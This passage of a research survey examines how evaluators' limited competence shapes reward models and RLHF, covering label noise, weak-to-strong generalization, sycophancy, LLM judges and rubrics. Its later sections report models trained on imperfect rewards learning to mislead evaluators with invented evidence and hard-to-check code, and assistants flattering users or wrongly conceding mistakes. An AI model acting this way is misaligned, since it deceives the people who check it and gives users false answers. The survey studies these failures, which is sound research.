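The test of the theory used a model of 2.8 billion parameters, with a strong reward model's scores as the ground truth. The proxy reward models were trained on pairs of responses written by the policy, by other models, or by a mixture of the two. The table shows the proxies trained only on the policy's pairs and only on other models' pairs, along with the ground truth and a copy of it whose scores were squeezed into a narrower range.

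| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative one is partly explained by the squeezed copy, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. For the first few passes, training on a proxy could raise true reward more than training on the ground truth, but with longer training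 the true reward leveled off sooner under a proxy and could fall. In best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

An evaluator's limited competence can either lower or raise the variance of the reward. If evaluators can tell sense from nonsense but not a good proof from a mediocre one, their labels on the policy's proofs will be nearly random. A reward model fitted to those labels will score the proofs almost equally, so training will be slow. But if the evaluators all prefer longer proofs, the scores will be far apart and the policy will quickly learn to write longer ones. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

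### Labels with random mistakes

The simplest way to study worse labels is to corrupt good ones. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated the labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, then made between 5% and 50% of them wrong. They used direct preference optimization to train a much smaller model on these labels, for summarizing Reddit posts and for helpful conversation. They measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's.

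When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it slightly harmed the model when the labels were random.

The $1/(c_k-\tfrac12)^2$ rule for random errors predicts this shape. Raising the share of wrong labels from 20% to 30% a little more than doubles the number of labels developers need, while raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples that number.

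*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found a similar loss when 40% of the human labels on chatbot answers were reversed. The trained model's accuracy in predicting preferences fell from 63.6% to 55.2%. Some of the original labels were already wrong, so the true error rates differed from the nominal ones.

Random errors weaken the training signal in the same way when a program or judge marks single answers as right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi show that these errors multiply the signal by Youden's index, which is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. If a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, the signal has 60% of its normal strength but still pushes the model toward right answers.

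Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three kinds of error: labels flipped at a fixed rate, mistakes that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in each answer's score. At the same error rate, all three did about the same damage, and the researchers concluded that the rate of error matters but the type doesn't. But all three were random errors that didn't favor any recognizable kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 30% of labels are wrong because the evaluators don't understand the subject.

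Models of annotators often treat lack of expertise as random error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both exhaustion and lack of expertise as causes of bad labels, but its mathematical model has only two kinds of annotator: careful ones, whose labels follow the population's preferences, and careless ones, who toss a coin. An annotator who is careless on 40% of items and otherwise always right would get 20% of labels wrong, at random. That describes a tired expert fairly well, but not a diligent novice who always falls for the same kind of bad answer.

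### Labellers who know more

Changing the labeller comes closer to varying how much the labeller understands. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google had language models of three sizes choose between summaries. The largest, PaLM 2 L, agreed with confident human labels 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest, PaLM 2 XS, 62.7%. They then fitted reward models to the largest and smallest labellers' choices, and used those reward models to train policies the size of PaLM 2 XS.

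People preferred the policy trained on the large labeller's choices to the untrained one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the small labeller's choices and 73% for human labels. The small labeller's agreement was 15 points lower than the large one's, but the policy trained on its choices was preferred only about three points less often. If the labellers' errors were random, each of the small one's labels would carry only about a fifth as much information as the large one's, so there were probably enough labels to average out most of the errors.

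How the researchers used the labeller mattered more than its size. When PaLM 2 XS scored the policy's answers directly during training, without a separate reward model, people preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 74% of the time. That was higher than the rate for the large labeller with a reward model.

The evidence so far concerns summaries of Reddit posts, which a small model can probably judge fairly well. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) studied general helpfulness and harmlessness. It trained a small model on human labels, then used it to label more pairs for a stronger policy. According to a follow-up, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the policy sometimes matched or beat one trained on human labels. However, the small model had learned from people, and the comparison doesn't show what would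 happen on questions that neither the model nor those people understood.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 people. Nvidia hired specialists for the harder subjects, requiring a relevant degree to label science and mathematics and work experience as a software engineer to label code. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most.

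A reward model trained only on the science labels reached 78.4% accuracy on RM-Bench, a test made of answer pairs in which the correct answer is known and the worse one often contains only a small error. A model trained only on the general labels reached 77.1%, with almost four times as many comparisons. This might mean that specialists' labels are more useful, but the two groups of labelers also judged different prompts. To isolate the effect of expertise, both groups would need to label the same science questions.

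A reward model trained only on the code specialists' labels did worse on code than one trained on the science labels. It scored 65.5% against 68.5% on RM-Bench's coding questions, and 54.8% against 66.7% on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the instructions they gave annotators were responsible, because these included comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the tests measure only correctness. The specialists may have been capable of finding bugs, but their labels also reflected style and comments.

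The researchers also trained policies, starting from a model that scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The table compares three reward models.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Trained policy on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Nvidia model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |
| General, science and code labels | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual labels | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |

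The reward model with the best score on RM-Bench produced the worst of the three policies. Length may be part of the reason. When both answers were short, the two newer reward models each preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, that rate fell to 59.8% for the model trained on general, science and code labels, but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. If Arena Hard's judge favors long answers, the policy that scored 87.0 may have gained some of its lead from length. The policies also trained on different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model.

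### Strong models trained on weak labels

The main objection to any competence limit is that a learner can surpass its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. The larger model nearly always became more accurate than the small one.

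To measure the improvement, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives the ceiling it could reach. The performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if a student model only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. In one test, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy taught a newer one, which reached 64.2%. With correct labels the newer one reached 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 42%. A second student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was 58% because it reached just 63.7% with correct labels. Since PGR is relative to what each student could have achieved, a higher PGR doesn't always mean a better model.

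GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 for 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment. It typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%.

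Results were much worse on the task closest to this report's subject, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, and almost never more than 20%. If the teacher were 60% accurate and the ceiling 75%, a student that recovered 10% would be 61.5% accurate. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF would work poorly for models far more capable than their evaluators. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy with them.

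In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 8 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 1.7 billion. On new pairs from the same dataset, these reward models averaged only 1.0 point below reward models trained on the original labels. On other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness, they were 6.4 points below. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 points of that shortfall, because reward models trained on the original labels also transferred badly.

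However, the teachers in this study were nearly as good as the ceiling, which left little room to fail. In one case the gap was only about 0.08 points, so a student's small improvement gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 1,537.5%. With such small gaps, the study can't show whether a strong model can learn from a much less able teacher.

### Which errors a learner copies

Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment that separates random from systematic errors almost perfectly. They recorded a language model's internal features on science questions and built simple classifiers from them to serve as teachers and students. Each teacher used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any teacher's mistakes exactly. It largely did, and was hardly more accurate than its teachers.

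The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct ones, flipping enough at random to match the teachers' accuracy. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The student reached about that teacher's accuracy, so it had discarded the random errors and kept the teacher's own.

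More labels can make a learner more likely to copy its teacher's errors. Suppose that the truth matches 80% of a teacher's labels, while a rule that imitates the teacher, including its consistent errors, matches 95%. Each label then favors the imitation by 0.30 natural log units on average. An ideal learner that started out thinking the truth a billion times more likely than the imitation would come to prefer the imitation after about 69 labels. If the teacher's errors are random, no rule can predict the labels better than the truth does, and more labels strengthen the learner's preference for the truth.

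Real networks don't combine evidence so neatly, but students in the main experiments did often improve at first and then get worse as they learned their teachers' mistakes. This happened before they had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a simplified network can likewise correct its teacher's labels early in training when data are plentiful, and reports that the network got worse with overtraining.

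What the student already knows also matters. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for a simple model that a student can learn the easy part of a task from its teacher and fill in the hard part from its earlier training. Goel and colleagues found evidence of this in 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks, where students gained more from teachers whose knowledge differed from their own. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that success in reinforcement learning with noisy or substitute rewards depended mostly on what the model had learned beforehand. Some models quickly reached a high reward by memorizing answers that their written reasoning didn't support.

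A student can discard its teacher's errors when they are random or follow a pattern that is harder to learn than the truth. It tends to copy them when they follow a simple cue, when training continues long enough, or when it starts with no better idea of the truth than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the teacher's confidence should match its accuracy, because the teacher's errors partly limit the student's.

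Human evaluators' mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes follow no simple pattern. But a large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and probably already represents what people find convincing. Burns and colleagues name this as an important difference between their experiments and the problem they want to solve. The students may also have had an unfair advantage, because their earlier training included text by people who could do the tasks well.

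Restricting evaluators to items they understand would avoid wrong labels, but the model would have to generalize to harder items. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. The study also included language tasks, on which large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

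## What under-qualified judges reward instead of quality

An evaluator who can't tell which of two answers is correct may judge them by something easier to see, and a policy can learn to produce it.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the request lowered it much less.

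A refusal is obvious, but finding a factual error may take a search. The workers who marked errors agreed closely about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well about factual errors (0.64). The small penalty for factual errors could still mean either that the people giving the scores missed them or that they noticed them and did not care much.

A second experiment suggests that people do miss factual errors. The researchers told models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the workers. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. Workers also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers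 counted fewer. The result would be stronger if people who didn't know the hypothesis had done the checking.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers contain a factual error, and that evaluators notice 60% of the errors in cautious answers but only 40% of those in assertive ones. The policy can then cut its apparent error rate from 12% to 8% by switching from a cautious tone to an assertive one, without correcting any errors.

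Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text a model had written for a different request. Workers scored it below the other text more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the request. Once workers had decided a text was bad, they seem to have found other faults in it too. Coyne's proposal to collect separate labels for tone and fact therefore requires evaluators who can judge the two separately.

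Assertive texts also got higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though better answers may just sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that this training rewards confidence.

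Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

### Differences that specialists notice

As outputs improve, crude faults disappear and evaluators have to judge finer ones. Machine translation reached this stage early. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did, based on crowdworkers' ratings of single sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) with professional translators, who preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents than isolated sentences. Even a skilled judge can't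 detect some errors from a single sentence, such as a name translated in two different ways.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) compared professional translators with non-experts as judges of the same machine translation system. The professionals agreed with each other more and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

Hiring more non-experts may not make up for their lack of expertise, because their mistakes may not be merely random. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals mark the errors in translations by leading systems from an annual contest. The professionals' ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' scores, and it put human translations clearly ahead. Random mistakes by the crowdworkers could have reordered nearly equal systems, but they should not have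 hidden a clear lead for human translators. Some automatic metrics also matched the professionals' judgments better than the crowdworkers did.

A story, unlike a translation, has no source to check it against. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), language models and trained writers imitated well-known authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers' verdicts were mixed. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's writing too.

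Whether the lay readers were wrong depends on what the label is for. Readers in the study judged how closely each passage matched the author's style and how well it was written. The match in style is close to a question of fact, and someone who has hardly read the author can get it wrong. On the quality of the writing, lay readers may simply like different things, and a developer who wants to please the general public has no reason to overrule them.

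Expertise might still help predict what the public will like later. A turn of phrase that charms a reader once may grate by the twentieth story, and people who read a lot may tire of it sooner. A label on a single pair of stories records only the first reaction.

### Answers from people without a view

Some evaluators have no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent annotators reversed many majority verdicts on harmfulness, and they also examined what form the inconsistency takes.

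Researchers used two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a request was. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms 36% were. Age, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators, so developers couldn't have used such traits to screen out the inconsistent ones in advance.

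In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same exchange more than once. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave no basis for a preference. For example, one annotator rated a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences the person had constructed on the spot. In one of these, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

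These classes depend on the researchers' interpretation of each exchange, and lack of knowledge can produce the same pattern. One PluriHarms annotator gave a rating of 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording, but a person who knew nothing about reactors could easily mistake the second request for an ordinary engineering question. Someone who understood reactors would probably have rated the two alike, so teaching the subject might help here, though it would not help with "Hello".

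The more inconsistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average rating. Part of this correlation could arise because someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter for consistency will therefore tend to keep people who find everything harmful, and their verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate.

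If inconsistent raters are only more lenient, their leniency would cancel out when the same person compares two outputs, as an examiner's severity does. It would still matter when developers use the scores to decide whether an output is harmful at all. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### LLM judges and professional advice

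*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 questions in each field and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them. The professionals and GPT-4 then chose the better answer to each question, and ten laypeople per field later did the same.

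| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Between professionals | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and professionals | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and professionals | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 and laypeople | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and laypeople | 76% | 76% |

The professionals' agreement with each other is a useful benchmark, but a judge could score higher. Suppose that every question has a better answer and that dietitians err independently and equally often. If they agree 75% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with each of them that often. If the 64% for GPT-4 is its average agreement with individual dietitians, GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time. If it is agreement with the dietitians' majority verdict, GPT-4 was right closer to 64% of the time.

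The differences are less certain than they look. Every GPT-4 figure in the table is a multiple of 4%, as it would be if each comparison covered 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed its agreement on only one question in each field, and a rate of 64% has a standard error of nearly 10 points. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between laypeople and professionals, but their test would overstate the strength of the evidence if it counted ten people's verdicts on the same question as independent.

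The written explanations show more clearly where GPT-4 fell short. Dietitians objected to false statements about carbohydrates and to advice that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often passed over such problems and praised details that the answer repeated from the question. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the professionals thought too much information could confuse or worry a patient.

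When GPT-4 was told to act as an expert, its agreement with psychologists about which answer was clearer fell from 70% to 40%, perhaps because the instruction made it favor technical language. Each such figure is based on only about ten questions.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agreed more with laypeople because developers had trained it on laypeople's preferences. If so, using GPT-4 to label new data would pass those preferences on to models trained on that data. But the study didn't test this explanation. GPT-4 and the laypeople could also have agreed because both lacked the expertise to notice the clinical problems and judged by the amount of detail instead.

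GPT-4 is now far behind the best judges, which score above 90% on pairs with a known correct answer. Those scores don't establish how well they would judge a therapist's advice, where the standard itself is uncertain. Three psychiatrists disagreed despite sharing a rubric, so a judge could hardly match all of them.

### Training against evaluators who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training on an imperfect reward makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For each task, evaluators judged 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after, without being told which was which.

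The 35 evaluators for the stories were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story, which was typically about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The ten evaluators for the programs were students experienced in Python, who had ten minutes and could run the code on their own test cases.

For the stories, Wen's team used two reward models. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about such stories. For programming, the team first observed evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each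 other (0.63).

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed what evaluators thought of them.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
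| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to 41.5%, which is worse than chance. Their competence $c_k$ fell because the model now wrote a different kind of answer, not because they had become less skilled readers. They weren't making less effort either. On the programs, they spent slightly longer (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests than before training.

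The trained model's arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of a made-up statistic. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their tests, which the programs often passed. One of these programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to find.

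Imperfect rewards seem to cause models to mislead evaluators, because models trained on true correctness did so far less often and also became more accurate. A detector had found deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at finding the mistakes that misled evaluators.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in that paper's training code. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy received it. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy therefore had little chance of learning the right answer, and the reward models, which received none of the story, had no way to recognize it.

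The ICLR Blogposts team repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they did not reproduce the original pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. They didn't rerun the human evaluations, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

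Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have time to check everything. The paper doesn't mention this and presents the setup as standard practice. The story results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They fit a more extreme case, in which neither the judge nor the policy has access to the facts. Such a judge can reward only how persuasive an argument sounds, and the resulting arguments then persuaded people who did have the story in front of them. When the judge and the policy both had the facts, giving right answers was evidently an easier way to earn reward.

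Wen and colleagues didn't compare more and less capable evaluators, so their results can't show how much skill or time evaluators would have needed to avoid being misled by the trained model.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer but added that they weren't sure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

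To find out whether evaluators encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and evaluators also favored truthful answers.

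Evaluators might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Another of Sharma's experiments tested whether evaluators could recognize a mistake. Crowdworkers compared two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user and explained why. They were judging answers written for someone else, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. More labels from similar workers might therefore not remove sycophancy on the hardest topics.

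The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception over a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. When the correction had no explanation, it preferred agreement for 95% of all misconceptions, so its preference depended heavily on how well the true answer was written.

Best-of-N sampling with this reward model made answers less sycophantic in some tests, while reinforcement learning with it made them more sycophantic in others. The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge picked.

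But agreeing with the user is often right, so a preference for agreement may be harmless. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates users' valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human preferences, including HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma used, and Community Alignment, which comes from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

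| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, evaluators favored agreement mainly when the user was right, but in Chatbot Arena they favored it most strongly when the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim. An LLM labeled which claims were valid and how much each answer agreed. Its labels matched those of the majority of human graders on 92% of a test set, but its mistakes could affect differences of a few points.

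Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, which may explain its result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that people who judge answers to their own questions will reward more sycophancy because they share any misconception in the question, while an independent evaluator may not. The data fit this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

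Shapira and colleagues also show how a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose that a user has stated a false belief, and the reward model gives every agreeing answer a score $\Delta$ higher than every correcting one. If training again multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, then

$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = e^{\lambda\Delta} \times \text{odds of agreeing before}$$

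If evaluators prefer agreement with a false belief in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives $\Delta = 0.2$. At $\lambda = 10$, a policy that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 65% of the time afterward. If evaluators instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, the same training would reduce agreement to about 3%. A policy that never agreed with the false belief before training would be unaffected, since there would be no agreement to amplify.

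The average preference across a dataset therefore matters less than the preference on prompts where the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues collected such prompts and had public reward models score 128 answers to each, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

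OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Shapira and colleagues cite public accounts that attribute such problems to overweighting short-term preference signals.

Replacing human evaluators with an LLM judge doesn't remove the risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 steps, the emphasized rubrics produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

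## Ways to help, select and check a weaker evaluator

Developers can supply some of the competence an evaluator lacks. A rubric lists what to look for, a critic points out possible flaws, and a tool can fetch evidence. Developers can also send each item to the person who judges that kind of item best, and use items with known answers to find out who that is. All of these methods still require skill. Either someone else must have it, such as the author of the rubric, or the evaluator needs only enough to answer an easier question, such as whether a criticism is right.

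### Rubrics

A rubric for AI outputs is typically a list of yes-or-no criteria for one particular request. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers to health questions this way, and *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians wrote 30 criteria for each case, and a different physician reviewed the case. Some criteria, such as those on clear communication, apply to many cases. About 42% appear in only one case, and many of these name a particular drug dose or test result.

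To score an answer, a judge sees the case, the answer and a single criterion, decides whether the answer meets it, and repeats this for all 30. If the answer meets $s$ criteria, its score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine of the 30 criteria scores 0%, one that meets 20 scores 52%, and one that meets all 30 scores 100%. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff by having physicians answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians judged that these answers met 10.2 criteria on average.

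GPT-5.2's answers met about 15.6 criteria, according to an LLM judge that was stricter than the physicians. This doesn't show that GPT-5.2 gave better advice, because the score only counts the points covered. A physician may leave out points that a patient doesn't need, while a model can mention them all with little effort. The criteria also have equal weight, so forgetting to tell a patient to call an ambulance lowers the score as much as omitting a source.

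Given the criteria, even a small judge, Qwen3-8B, matched the decisions of two groups of physicians about as closely as the groups matched each other. It scored 0.78 with one group and 0.77 with the other on macro-F1, which weighs met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 for perfect agreement. The two groups averaged 0.77 with each other. Training on physicians' decisions raised the judge's scores to 0.84 and 0.81.

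Writing the criteria takes more expertise than applying them. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had 38 professionals write 80 tasks and their rubrics in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each professional passed a test of subject knowledge and spent 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers still marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. But when other specialists checked whether answers met the finished criteria, they agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.91). One criterion requires a finance report to say that breaking a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. Only someone who knows the field would think to require this, but any careful reader can check whether the report says it.

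Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how much it matters who writes the rubric. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges chose between the answers without a rubric, with one they had written themselves, or with one that people had written.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
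|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The first column understates how well these judges do on ordinary pairs, because the researchers looked for misleading pairs. The gap between the other two columns is more informative, since only the rubric changed. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria, but stayed at about 57% when it generated more rubrics of its own.

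The models' rubrics often missed requirements that the user hadn't stated. In one example, a user asked what 120,000 in savings would come to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate. The model's rubric only checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate. *RubricRAG* (2026) also reports that model-written rubrics left out clinically grounded criteria, although showing the model human rubrics for similar questions helped.

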